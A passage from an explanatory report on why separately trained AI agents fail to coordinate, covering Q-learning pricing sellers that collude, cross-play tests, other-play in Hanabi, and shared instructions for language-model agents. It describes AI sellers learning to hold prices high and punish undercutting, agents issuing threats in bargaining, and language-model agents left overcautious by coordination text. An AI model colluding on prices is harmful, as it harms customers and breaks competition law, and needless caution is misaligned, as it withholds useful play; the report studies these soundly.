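Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested what sellers retain if they stop learning when they enter the market. They argue that firms will train mostly in simulation, because trying random prices on real customers is expensive. Their sellers chose from 20 prices and trained at eight levels of production cost, with average profit indices between 0.70 and 0.87.

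When Eschenbaum and colleagues paired frozen sellers from runs that differed only in their random seed, average profits fell to the competitive level and stayed there however long the sellers played. If the sellers could keep learning, collusion returned, but this again took a great many rounds.

Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, in which a learner adapts so closely to its training conditions that it performs poorly elsewhere. Each seller had adapted to the responses of one partner. When the new partner also had a different production cost, the index fell by 72% on average. The higher indices in these pairings came mainly from the lower-cost seller's large profit, so they are weak evidence that cooperation survived.

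Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on a larger scale. They trained 1,024 pairs for two million rounds each, froze them, and randomly matched sellers from different runs 2,000 times. For each matching, they averaged the long-run price over all 225 possible starting states.

| Study | What differed between the runs | Still learning? | Index with training partner | Index with new partner |
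|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Seed | Yes | 0.85 (profits) | About 0.20 at first (profits) |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | Seed | No | 0.70 to 0.87 (profits) | About 0 (profits) |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Seed | No | 0.669 (prices) | 0.134 (prices) |

The first and last rows are more similar than they appear. If both sellers charged the same price, price indices of 0.669 and 0.134 would correspond to profit indices of about 0.87 and 0.22.

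Disagreement about the price did not cause the sellers' failure, though agents in Bach or Stravinsky may fail because they insist on different concerts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers from pairs that had settled on the same price, and the index was 0.138, almost exactly as low as for the other matchings.

The starting prices help explain how this can happen. Suppose two pairs have each settled on a constant price of 1.775 for both sellers. If a seller from one pair meets a seller from the other and both have just charged 1.775, they will keep charging it indefinitely. But from most other starting prices, they have to reach 1.775 through a series of price changes, and each has learned only the series it followed with its old partner.

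### Looking for a punishment rule

Sellers that had learned a general rule for punishing undercutting might be expected to use it against new partners too. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore examined whether the apparent punishment was really punishment. They first confirmed the earlier result. After one seller was forced to cut its price, the other lowered its own in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and 1,006 pairs returned to their earlier behaviour.

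They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level for a round. The other seller cut its price in 960 pairs, from an average of about 1.78 to 1.51, even though a rival's price rise brings it more customers. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, found the same response in a smaller set of trained pairs.

This is odd behaviour for a cartel, but the sellers may still have a punishment rule, since some of the trigger strategies described earlier would also punish a price rise. Lowering their prices after a rival's cut doesn't prove that they have one, because a seller that simply chose the most profitable reply to its rival's last price would do the same. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, estimate that this ordinary response accounts for a third to a half of the apparent punishment among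 their own sellers when the rival could see the cut.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso next matched each trained seller with a partner that really did punish, a scripted grim-trigger player that punished by permanently charging the competitive price. Play began at a cooperative price so that the script would not start by punishing. Within four rounds, 1,577 of the 2,048 sellers (77%) had undercut the script, and they never returned to cooperation.

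These sellers could have kept a profitable arrangement by doing nothing. They may have failed as much because the starting price was unfamiliar as because they lacked foresight. Pairs settle on different prices, so many sellers had probably rarely seen the starting price late in training. The sellers also did poorly against partners that posed no threat. Their price index averaged 0.155 across nine scripted partners and was only 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price.

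A further test examined why prices return after a disturbance. Once two sellers are frozen, their last two prices determine the next two. There are only 225 states, so play must eventually settle into an attractor, which is either a constant pair of prices or a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of sellers (89%), every starting state led to the same attractor, so their prices will always return to the old pattern after any disturbance.

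Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared the trained pairs with pairs whose tables they had filled with random numbers.

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of states leading to the main attractor | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Trials that returned to the earlier prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average number of rounds to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |

Prices usually return to their old level even with random tables, so a return is poor evidence of a strategy. Training makes the return faster and more reliable.

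Calvano and colleagues had reported a similar figure, with 92% of pairs returning to their long-run prices from every state, but they regarded it as a sign that cooperation was robust. The result fits both interpretations, because two sufficiently patient agents using win-stay, lose-shift also return to cooperation from every state, and they are in equilibrium. A pair can therefore have a single attractor and still punish deviations effectively. Distinguishing the two interpretations requires checking whether a seller could do better by departing from the path.

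### Most pairs were not in equilibrium

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held one seller's table fixed and calculated the most profitable strategy against it. The calculation is manageable, with 225 states, and accounts for every future response by the fixed seller.

On average, a seller would have earned 17.5% more by playing the best response to its partner than by playing the strategy it had learned. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were playing a best response. Both sellers were doing so in just one of the 1,024 pairs, making it the only pair in an exact equilibrium.

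This result is compatible with the finding that undercutting doesn't pay, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also confirmed. In their test, a one-round undercut lost money in 92% of pairs. The tests differ in what the seller does next. In the one-round test, it immediately goes back to following its own table, which may lead it through a costly price war. A seller planning its best strategy can choose a better price in every later round as well. The learned responses therefore deter a one-round undercut followed by a return to the table, but not a well-planned deviation.

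Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their pairs were in equilibrium in the states they actually visited, and that the average loss from imperfect responses was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that this calculation considered only one-step improvements, after which the seller returns to its learned strategy. If so, the two results are consistent, but only the more demanding calculation tests for a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

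Training time explains part of the gap. Calvano and colleagues trained until the sellers' preferred prices had not changed for 100,000 rounds, while the 1,024 pairs trained for a fixed period. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the stricter rule and found that the best strategy still earned 10.4% more on average. Five pairs are too few for a precise figure, but none of the main results disappeared.

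The collapse in cross-play is therefore not a clear case of equilibrium selection failure, because nearly all of these sellers came from pairs that were not in equilibrium. The results show that agents can depend heavily on their training partners even when the pair is not in equilibrium, but they don't measure how often agents with sound punishment rules would clash.

The payoff limit Stastny and colleagues derived doesn't protect these sellers' developers, because it applies only if the training partner was playing a best response. Here the training partner usually wasn't, so a better-informed rival could take advantage of the agent.

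Luo and colleagues score pretrained pricing policies separately on how well they cooperate with their training partner and how well they do against an opponent that plays a best response. One of their categories consists of policies in the top third for cooperation and the bottom third against the best-response opponent.

### Why sellers respond badly to unfamiliar prices

The table is large enough to hold a proper punishment rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such rules by hand, one that punished for as long as the rival undercut and one that punished forever, and both worked as intended. The problem must therefore be in how the sellers learn.

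Early in training, both sellers try many prices. But each is learning to respond to a partner that chooses mostly at random, so there is no stable behaviour to reward or punish. Later, the partner becomes more predictable, but by then both sellers rarely leave their usual prices, so they get little chance to learn how their partner would now respond to other prices.

By a rough calculation, most of the relevant experience comes early in training. A seller typically reaches an out-of-the-way cell by chance when both sellers have just picked random prices and it then picks another random price. The probability of this is proportional to ε³, so half of all such visits happen while ε is above 0.79. With the typical setting, that is the first 58,000 rounds. The sellers that Eschenbaum and colleagues trained took more than two million rounds on average to converge.

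A seller's estimates for unusual states are largely left over from an earlier stage of training, when its partner behaved quite differently. This does little harm with the original partner, because the pair has learned a path back to its usual prices. A new partner leads the seller into states where both sellers' estimates are unreliable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the high prices last because neither seller tries the profitable deviations.

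They tested this explanation by giving the sellers more prices to choose from without increasing the training time. This spreads the same experience over more cells, so collusion should weaken. The price index did fall, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200.

However, the largest table has eight million cells, four times the number of training rounds. If its initial values are based on a rival that picks prices at random, as in the original experiment, an untrained seller would charge about 1.58, which also gives an index of 0.23. The result for 200 prices may therefore only reflect how little the sellers had learned.

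The prices may have risen because of spontaneous coupling rather than threats. In spontaneous coupling, two learners that always play each other update their estimates from the same sequence of prices. If one tries a high price, the other earns more at whatever price it was charging, and both may come to favour higher prices.

Arslan and colleagues tested one implication of this idea by randomly assigning sellers either to keep the same partner or to rotate among three. A small Q-learning table set the prices, although each seller also had a small language model attached. Keeping the same partner raised the profit index by 0.27, averaged over training. Coupling would produce such an effect, but only about half of the researchers' more specific predictions from the theory came true.

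Another test used simpler sellers, with no language model, to check whether training with several partners prepares an agent for partners it hasn't trained with. When paired with sellers from a separate experiment, sellers trained with one partner lost 0.28 on the index, while those that rotated among several during training lost 0.18. The difference is in the expected direction, but the uncertainty is large enough that rotating partners may have no benefit.

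### Sellers that ignore their rivals

Eschenbaum and colleagues found one way to keep prices high when sellers change partners. They trained sellers that could see only their own last price, not their rival's. At the higher production costs, these sellers also learned to charge high prices. Having no information about their partners, they had much less to overfit to, and their profits were almost the same with new partners as with old ones.

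A frozen seller that sees only its own last price can't enforce high prices, because it will charge the same sequence of prices whatever its rival does. The rival can therefore choose the most profitable reply in each round without being punished. If neither seller can see the other's prices, they are in equilibrium only if both choose best replies in every round, which means charging the competitive price, or one close to it if the available prices are widely spaced.

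Suppose one seller always charges 1.775 in the market described above. Its rival earns 0.322 per round by charging the same price and 0.353 by charging 1.60. The rival can therefore undercut forever and earn almost 10% more every round.

Arslan and colleagues also found that prices could carry over to new partners without enforcement. Giving frozen sellers an unfamiliar partner from the same run lowered the index by 0.33 when sellers could see their rival's price, but by only 0.02 when they couldn't. Yet at 80% of the starting points tested in the lasting pairs with hidden prices, a seller could cut its price by four steps, profit immediately and face no response.

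Sellers can sometimes collude without seeing each other's prices. A seller that notices a sudden fall in its own sales could suspect undercutting and respond. Once they were frozen, the sellers in these experiments could not react to their sales.

A tester who looked only at cross-play scores would rate these blind sellers as the most reliable cooperators. They do cooperate reliably with one another, but any partner that learns to undercut them can exploit them. Testers should therefore combine cross-play with a search for the best response to each agent.

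### What happens with larger learners

The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which two sellers use small Q-learning tables in a single simulated market. Bichler and colleagues note that there is little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. These experiments also give both sellers the same settings, and Grondin and colleagues found that it was difficult for both to earn high profits when one stopped exploring sooner than the other. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) argues that a developer choosing settings strategically would not let exploration fade away.

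Neural networks might do better because they generalise. When a Q-learning seller tries a price, it updates one cell of its table, whereas a network also changes its estimates for similar prices. The network could therefore learn sensible responses to situations it has rarely seen. It could also generalise wrongly, so only a test can show whether networks do better.

In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained 100 pairs of neural-network sellers with soft actor-critic, a method that can choose any price within a range. Training took only about 50,000 rounds, but the sellers' average profit index was about 0.30, below the 0.40 that random pricing would earn. Undercutting for one round was unprofitable in 36% of tests.

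That figure is weak evidence of learned punishment. After 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive, 41% of undercuts were unprofitable. The one-round test also can't rule out that a longer deviation would be profitable, as noted above. Frick did find pairs with high prices and a clear pattern of punishment and recovery, but left rematching to future work.

Other studies differ on how readily neural-network sellers collude. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) reports average indices of 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for DQN, two widely used deep-learning methods, when sellers play their training partners. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that both methods produce near-competitive prices, and that pairing one with the other makes collusion even less likely. In the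 same study, sellers using these methods quickly outperformed pretrained Q-learning sellers, as one would expect if the tables can be exploited.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also provides some evidence by pairing a language model with a Q-learning seller. Two language-model sellers reached sustained collusion after an average of 195 rounds. When one of them instead met a Q-learning seller that had already trained with another partner, the pair never reached sustained collusion in ten runs of 1,000 rounds, whether the Q-learning seller was frozen or still learning.

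These results suggest that differences between methods can prevent collusion, but they don't isolate the effect of training sellers separately. To isolate it, a tester would have to freeze neural-network sellers from many runs of one method, pair sellers from different runs, and calculate how much a best response could earn against each. This calculation is harder for a network than for a lookup table, because a network can respond to a continuous range of prices. A tester could instead train a new seller against each frozen one and use its earnings as a lower bound on what a best response could earn.

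## What developers can do before deployment

The remedies developers can use before their agents interact require different amounts of contact between developers. A developer acting alone can restrict what a pricing agent observes, but this leaves the agent open to undercutting. Developers who agree on a training method can remove some mismatches without showing each other their agents. Developers who negotiate directly can try to agree on which equilibrium their agents will play.

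### A shared training method

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu and colleagues asked which learning method independent designers should all adopt if their agents must work together in games nobody can foresee. The designers are allowed to agree on the method, but not on the policies it produces or on names for the actions.

In a simple example, two players each pull one of ten levers and are paid only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained by self-play learn to pull one of the nine, but which one varies from run to run. Agents from separate runs therefore match about one time in nine and average 0.11.

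Other-play changes the partner that an agent meets in training. In each training game it relabels the partner's actions and observations at random, using only relabellings that leave the game unchanged, which are called symmetries. It looks for the policies π₁ and π₂ that maximise

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where J is the expected payoff and the average is over random symmetries φ. In the lever game, the symmetries shuffle the nine levers that pay 1. The tenth stays where it is, because no other lever has its payoff. If the two players pull the tenth lever with probabilities q and r, their expected payoff is

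0.9qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)/9.

The expected reward is highest when q and r are both 1, so other-play agents from every run pull the tenth lever and get 0.9. If all ten levers gave a reward of 1, agents from separate runs could expect no more than 0.1. Making one lever slightly worse lets them get nine times as much, because they can all single out that lever.

Other-play helps only if both developers adopt it. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that an agent trained to do well against a pool of self-play agents would also pull one of the nine levers. That still earns only 0.11. If only one developer switched to other-play, it would do even worse, because its agent would never match a self-play partner. But if both switch, neither gains by switching back. Choosing a training method is therefore also an equilibrium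 selection problem, though an easy one here, because both developers prefer the same outcome.

### Scores in Hanabi

Most tests of these methods use Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give hints about colours and numbers from a limited supply, and score up to 25 points for building five coloured stacks in number order. The colours are interchangeable, so there are 120 ways to relabel them.

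In the card game Hanabi, agents trained by self-play turn hints into private codes. One agent that Hu and colleagues examined named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card". An agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

Two later studies changed the method. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) had agents learn which relabellings to use. A relabelling was allowed if it turned one high-scoring policy into another, even if it altered the game's rules. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used no relabelling. They trained agents with PPO, a standard learning method, and raised its entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices random during training. After training, each agent always takes its most likely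 action.

| Study | Training method | Score with training partner | Score with partner from another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| | Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| | Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| | Other-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Muglich and colleagues | Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 |
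| | Other-play with the colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| | Other-play with learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |
| Forkel and colleagues | PPO, entropy bonus 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| | Off-belief learning | 24.35 | 24.30 |
| | PPO, entropy bonus 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |

Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so no move can carry a coded message. K-level reasoning instead trains each level of agent to respond to the level below it. Hu and colleagues tried this earlier but never reached 2.5 points in cross-play. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) obtained competitive scores by training all levels at the same time.

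Scores from different studies are hard to compare. PPO with a low entropy bonus scored 15.45 with new partners in one study, while ordinary PPO scored 4.02 in another, although the two did almost equally well with their training partners. In the second study, changing a single setting eliminated nearly all of the difference between scores with training partners and scores with new ones. The effect was larger with five players, where scores with new partners rose from 0.32 to as much as 23.59.

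Forkel and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough entropy bonus, training reaches the same policies from every starting point. The proof assumes an idealised learner that stores a separate entry for every possible history and learns in infinitely small steps. It doesn't guarantee that the policies perform well. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, agents from different runs became compatible only when the bonus was so large that they had hardly learned to play.

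In a toy game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off without losing points, but "on" could mean either animal. She can also give up and take 1 point, or lose some points to show Bob the animal. When showing the animal loses 3 points, agents trained with a large bonus show it and earn 7. When it loses 8, showing it would still earn 2, but the agents give up and take 1, because Bob's guesses during training are too random for Alice to risk the loss.

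Developers who adopt such a method need to agree on some of its settings. Forkel and colleagues found that agents trained with different entropy bonuses worked well together only if the bonuses were high and fairly similar. The exact code may matter less. Wolski and colleagues compared 22 versions of other-play that also varied the discount factor, and this variation did not make the versions that played competently less compatible. But the discount factor does not affect whether a player will cheat in the game they used, whereas it does in the prisoner's dilemma.

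Removing private codes also helps agents play with partners who have made no prior agreement with them. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points when playing with an other-play agent that Hu and colleagues had trained, and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

### When other-play produces incompatible agents

Other-play can have more than one best solution. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a two-round game in which two players each pull one of two levers. The players get 1 each time they match and −1 each time they don't, and each sees what the other pulled after the first round.

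The players can't tell the levers apart, so they have to choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other lever. If they don't match, they choose at random again. The first round is worth 0 on average, and the second is worth 1 after a match and 0 on average after a mismatch, so either policy earns an average of 0.5 when both players use it. But if one agent has learned to repeat and the other to switch, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and they average −0.5. If half of all training runs learn each policy, agents from separate runs average 0, the same as if they had guessed in both rounds.

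Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this flaw, rather than imperfect training, may explain the gap of more than 8 points that other-play alone left in Hanabi. The learned symmetries that Muglich and colleagues use don't fix the two-lever game either, but adding a third lever does. Players who matched can repeat their choice, since switching would leave them two levers to choose between, and players who didn't match can both move to the lever neither has pulled.

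Treutlein and colleagues propose a shared tie-breaking function as a fix. Each developer trains several policies with other-play, scores them all with the function and deploys the one with the highest score. In their experiments, the function was a neural network with fixed random weights. Its input was records of play with the original labels removed, so the first lever pulled was always numbered 0 and the next new one 1. With up to 32 policies to choose from, agents from separate runs came close to the best possible score.

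They then object that the repair requires everyone to share a random network, which is itself the kind of arbitrary convention that zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. They would prefer a principle that developers could arrive at separately, such as favouring simple policies, which might select "repeat" over "switch". The objection has little force for two companies that are in contact. They can easily share a random seed, and neither has a reason to refuse as long as it doesn't care which tie-break they use.

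### Other-play when interests conflict

All of these tests use games in which the players share a single reward. Treutlein and colleagues note that in other games the players may also prefer different equilibria. Any claim about what other-play would do in repeated games of that kind is therefore an inference. The table applies the definition of other-play to the games from earlier sections, assuming that each agent maximises its own payoff and that a symmetry may exchange the players.

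| Stage game | Relabellings that leave the game unchanged | What other-play leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | Swapping the choices, exchanging the players, or both | Whether to repeat or switch after the first match |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Exchanging the players | How to respond to a defection |
| Symmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Exchanging the players and swapping the choices together | Whether to stay with the first concert they share or take turns |
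| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | None | Which concert to attend |

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation and defection have different payoffs, so other-play can't swap them, but it can swap the players, which removes some unequal arrangements. In the two-round cycle from the first section, one agent defects in every even round while the other cooperates. If the players are swapped at random, two agents that both expect to be the one defecting will sometimes meet, and both will defect in the second round. Steady cooperation avoids this problem because both agents always take the same action.

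Other-play doesn't help agents choose the same punishment trigger. Cooperating agents earn the same under different triggers as long as nobody makes a mistake, and relabelling the partner doesn't change that. The tie-breaking function also fails, because it scores records of play, and agents that always cooperate produce the same record whichever trigger they use.

Developers could make more progress by agreeing to train with deliberate errors. When each rule plays its own copy, errors lower the payoff of win-stay, lose-shift much less than that of tit-for-tat or grim trigger, so training would tend to favor it. Errors would also make the rules produce different records, which a tie-breaking function could tell apart. The function would still have to choose among many rules, since Murase and Baek found many ways of returning to cooperation.

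In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, one player gets 4 from the first concert and 2 from the second, while the other gets 1 and 2. No relabelling leaves these payoffs unchanged, so other-play is the same as self-play. Agreeing to maximise the sum of payoffs would select the first concert, but that selection would come entirely from the choice of welfare function.

Other-play is also not always in each developer's interest when preferences differ. Suppose two developers use it to maximise the sum of their payoffs in a single round of the symmetric game, which pays (3, 2) or (2, 3). Each agent would choose its own favourite half the time, so they would match half the time and average 1.25 each. But an agent that always chose its favourite against such a partner would average 1.5, so each developer would be tempted to break the agreement.

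A large entropy bonus could make matters worse by training agents to act almost at random. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, such a partner can't reliably reward cooperation, so defecting earns about 1 more per round. If each agent then took its most likely action after training, both would always defect, making them compatible but earning them 1 each per round.

In a single round of the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, once training with an entropy bonus of weight α settles, each player's log-odds of choosing Bach (B) over Stravinsky (S) equal its expected gain from choosing B instead of S, divided by α. The table shows the results.

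| Entropy bonus | Row player chooses B | Column player chooses B | Most likely actions | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 65% | B and B | 4, 1 |
| 2 | 61% | 48% | B and S | 0, 0 |

With a bonus of 2, each player leans towards its own favourite because it can't predict the other. Each ends up playing its favourite every time, so they always clash. The gap between self-play and cross-play is zero because the agents fail just as badly with their training partners as with new ones. The result depends on the units of reward, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving the bonus.

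### Shared instructions for language models

Developers of language-model agents can share a coordination method as text. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, propose a "coordination-friendly definition", a short set of principles that every developer would add to its agent's instructions. Their hand-written version warns the agent against signals that it could replace with equivalent ones and divisions of roles that the players could reverse.

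They tested the text on a version of the cat-and-dog game in which showing the animal leaves the pair with 5. Without the text, models from different companies often relied on the light and disagreed about what it meant. With the text, they consistently showed the animal and earned the 5. The text also reduced failures in six of nine small games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2, but in those tests each model played with a copy of itself. The text helped much less when the models wrote a complete strategy as code.

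The text can also make agents too cautious. They kept choosing the safe option even in games where they could have built up a convention as they played. Hayler and colleagues consider this better than relying on a convention that the partner doesn't share. But repeated games offer this chance to build conventions, so excessive caution would do more harm there. All nine games were fully cooperative, and advice to avoid reversible roles is little help when the roles are unequal from the start.

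### What developers could agree on

Developers who negotiate directly can settle more than a training method. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, describes their position as a game in its own right. In this learning game, the players are the developers, and each developer's move is the learning algorithm it deploys. Its payoff is the reward its agent collects from then on. Two algorithms σ₁ and σ₂ are in equilibrium if

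V₁(σ₁, σ₂) ≥ V₁(σ₁′, σ₂)

for every other algorithm σ₁′ that the first developer could deploy, and the same holds for the second. V₁ is the first developer's long-run payoff. The model assumes that each agent's reward captures exactly what its developer wants.

Clifton looks for a pair of algorithms that is in equilibrium and does well under a welfare function that both developers accept. In equilibrium, neither developer would gain by secretly deploying a different algorithm. In a game where cheating is tempting, this requires algorithms that punish departures from the agreed plan.

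The most thorough agreement would specify both learning algorithms in full, including the path of play, the punishment trigger and any tie-breaks, but it would require each company to reveal a great deal about its product. A looser agreement on a welfare function makes coordination less certain, because different pairs of algorithms can maximise the same function. In Clifton's example, the asymmetric game of Chicken, two agents designed to equalise payoffs can still collide if they take turns in different orders.

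The developers might instead agree only on a bargaining procedure for the encounters with the highest stakes. Their agents would follow a common rule for judging how fair a proposal is and for punishing an agent that refuses the fairest one. Each developer could decide how its agent behaves in all other encounters.

Current machine learning makes some of these agreements hard to write down. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, a trained agent's standard for an acceptable bargain may exist only implicitly in its policy, so developers can't directly set it to an agreed value. They could instead agree on rewards, training environments or limits to the policies that an agent may learn. A third party could also supply a bargaining module for every company to build into its system. Companies could all adopt the module without any agreement if it were better than the alternatives.

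The essay's other option is for the developers to build one joint system. That removes bargaining between agents, but the developers still have to bargain over what the system should pursue and how to divide its ownership.

Sellers have less freedom to use these remedies. Competition law in the United States, the European Union and many other places forbids rivals from agreeing on prices. Two sellers who agreed to train their agents towards the same high price, or to make them punish undercutting in the same way, would risk breaking the law even if the agents never communicated.

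### Why developers may agree more easily than their agents

Negotiating over a welfare function can reproduce the original conflict, as described earlier. But the Center on Long-Term Risk essay argues that developers are better placed to resolve it than the capable systems they will later deploy. Early on, developers don't know which arrangement will favour them, but they know that conflict would be damaging. Their negotiation is therefore closer to a pure coordination problem, which a simple exchange of messages can solve.

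This effect can be strong in the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game. Suppose a developer doesn't yet know which of the two positions its agent will occupy.

| Welfare function | Row player's payoff | Column player's payoff | Average if both positions are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Product | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Smallest payoff | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Two developers who knew their positions would rank these functions in opposite orders. If each thinks both positions are equally likely, both prefer the sum. More generally, a developer with probability r of being the row player expects 1 + 3r under the sum, 1.5 + 1.5r under the product and 2 under the smallest payoff. The sum is best whenever r is above 1/3, so both developers prefer it unless one of them expects to be the column player with a probability of at least 2/3. This assumes that they care only about average payoffs.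 A risk-averse developer might prefer the guaranteed 2.

The argument also depends on timing, because companies with established products may already know whether their agents will mostly buy or sell, or whether their costs are higher than a rival's.

The Center on Long-Term Risk essay treats the developers' choice between compatible designs as another game of Bach or Stravinsky. If one developer chooses first and the other can see that choice, the second does best by choosing a compatible design. In a close race, both may commit to a design before seeing the other's, and the designs may be incompatible. Releasing successive versions gives the developers more chances to coordinate, but each may also hold out for a while, hoping that the other will give way in its next release.

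The essay argues that once developers have agreed, they have little reason to cheat, because both lose if their systems don't match. That is true of Bach or Stravinsky, but in a game like the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can profit by departing from the agreed path, so developers would also need the punishments that Clifton includes.

### Different beliefs about the partner

Agents can clash even if their developers have agreed on an equilibrium, because the agents may hold different beliefs about facts that only one side knows. Clifton calls this the prior selection problem. A prior is the probability an agent assigns to something before seeing any evidence. Standard theory for games with private information assumes all players start from the same prior, but there is no reason to expect this of separately trained agents.

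In Clifton's example, one agent demands resources from another and threatens to harm it if it refuses. The threatener may or may not be able to commit itself to carrying out the threat. Suppose the target would lose 2 by giving in and 10 if it were harmed. The target should give in if it thinks the probability that the threatener is committed is above 20%.

Suppose the threatening agent can in fact commit itself. It thinks a reasonable target would put the probability at 30%, so it expects the target to give in and makes the commitment. The target puts the probability at 10% and refuses. The threatening agent then carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. This would not have happened if both had used the same estimate, because at 30% the target would have given in, and at 10% the threatening agent would have expected a refusal and made no commitment.

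Ordinary cooperation can fail in the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma at γ = 0.4, as calculated earlier, grim trigger is worth using only if an agent is at least 75% confident that its partner uses it too. An agent that starts out 80% confident will cooperate and one that starts out 70% confident will defect, even though they have the same payoffs and information.

Developers could agree on how their agents form such estimates. Clifton suggests agreeing on a formula that measures how well a probability fits the evidence both agents have seen, and using the probability that fits best. Averaging the agents' reported probabilities would give the target of a threat a reason to lie, since it gains by understating how seriously it takes the threat. Agreeing on a formula requires less disclosure than sharing whole algorithms, but the agents still have to recognise when to apply it.

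### Is the real problem not knowing the partner?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that choosing an equilibrium and choosing a prior are both parts of a more general problem, which is that an agent's best action depends on its partner and the agent doesn't know who its partner is. If it had accurate probabilities for the possible partners, it could work out the best response. Shah added that two agents usually can't both have accurate probabilities, because one agent's beliefs about the other would have to include the other's beliefs about the first, and so on without end. He also worried that theories about optimal agents would lead to solutions that don't work for real ones.

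Clifton agreed that ignorance of the partner was central, but replied that developers can arrange in advance for their agents to know the relevant facts about each other. A common prior also stops the endless chain of beliefs about each other's beliefs, though somebody has to choose the prior. Shah answered that developers who coordinated so completely would in effect be deploying a single agent. Another researcher in the discussion thought partial coordination was possible, because developers might be able to agree on priors and equilibria without foreseeing every situation their agents would face.

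In the lever game, a developer who knows exactly how self-play agents behave can train the best possible response to them and still score only 0.11. If the developers agree to use other-play, their agents score 0.9, because the agreement changes what the partners do. This supports Clifton on that point. Shah's objection matters more when there is no agreement, or when the partner comes from a company that never joined it.

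An agreement may also stop working when circumstances change. In the position paper *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, define cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones. On this view, a developer can't complete this process in training, because people, institutions and other agents respond to an agent once it is in use, and their responses can move everyone to a different equilibrium.

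Trivedi and colleagues answer the objection that a single well-aligned system would be easier to oversee than many interacting ones by arguing that even a single system has to deal with people, institutions and other software that adapt to it, and that a mistake in its design would have no independent check. They also argue that competition won't necessarily weed out uncooperative agents. Competition favours cooperation when partners meet repeatedly, can identify one another and can punish bad conduct, but AI agents may be anonymous or change with every update. The paper offers arguments and examples but no experiment that compares agreed agents with adaptive ones.

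Trivedi and colleagues propose tests in which an agent's partners change their own strategies in response to it. Ordinary tests, including cross-play grids of frozen policies, measure an agent against a fixed set of situations. For the proposed tests, the tester would have to decide how the partners learn and how far they reason about the agent's reasoning about them. The tester would also have to specify which kind of equilibrium the tester is looking for, since the score describes the whole group of agents and not only the one under test.

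## Learning about the partner during play

Most of the remedies in the previous section require developers to agree on something before their agents meet. Without an agreement, the agents might still find a common equilibrium by watching each other and adjusting. The norm-adaptive agents described earlier do this in a limited way, by switching between welfare functions that their developers supplied. More generally, game theorists have found that players who start with different expectations can learn to play an equilibrium under some conditions, but the equilibrium may be poor, and the players may lose a lot before they reach it.

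### Beliefs that contain a grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer proved the best-known positive result in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). Each player starts with a probability for every strategy its opponent might be using. After each round, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which favours the strategies that best predicted what happened. It always plays a best response to its current beliefs. The players know their own payoffs but don't need to know each other's. They also don't need a common prior (the same starting beliefs), which separately trained agents may lack.

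The main condition, which Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth, is that each player assigns some positive probability, however small, to the strategy its opponent is actually using. Both players then eventually predict the rest of the game accurately, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

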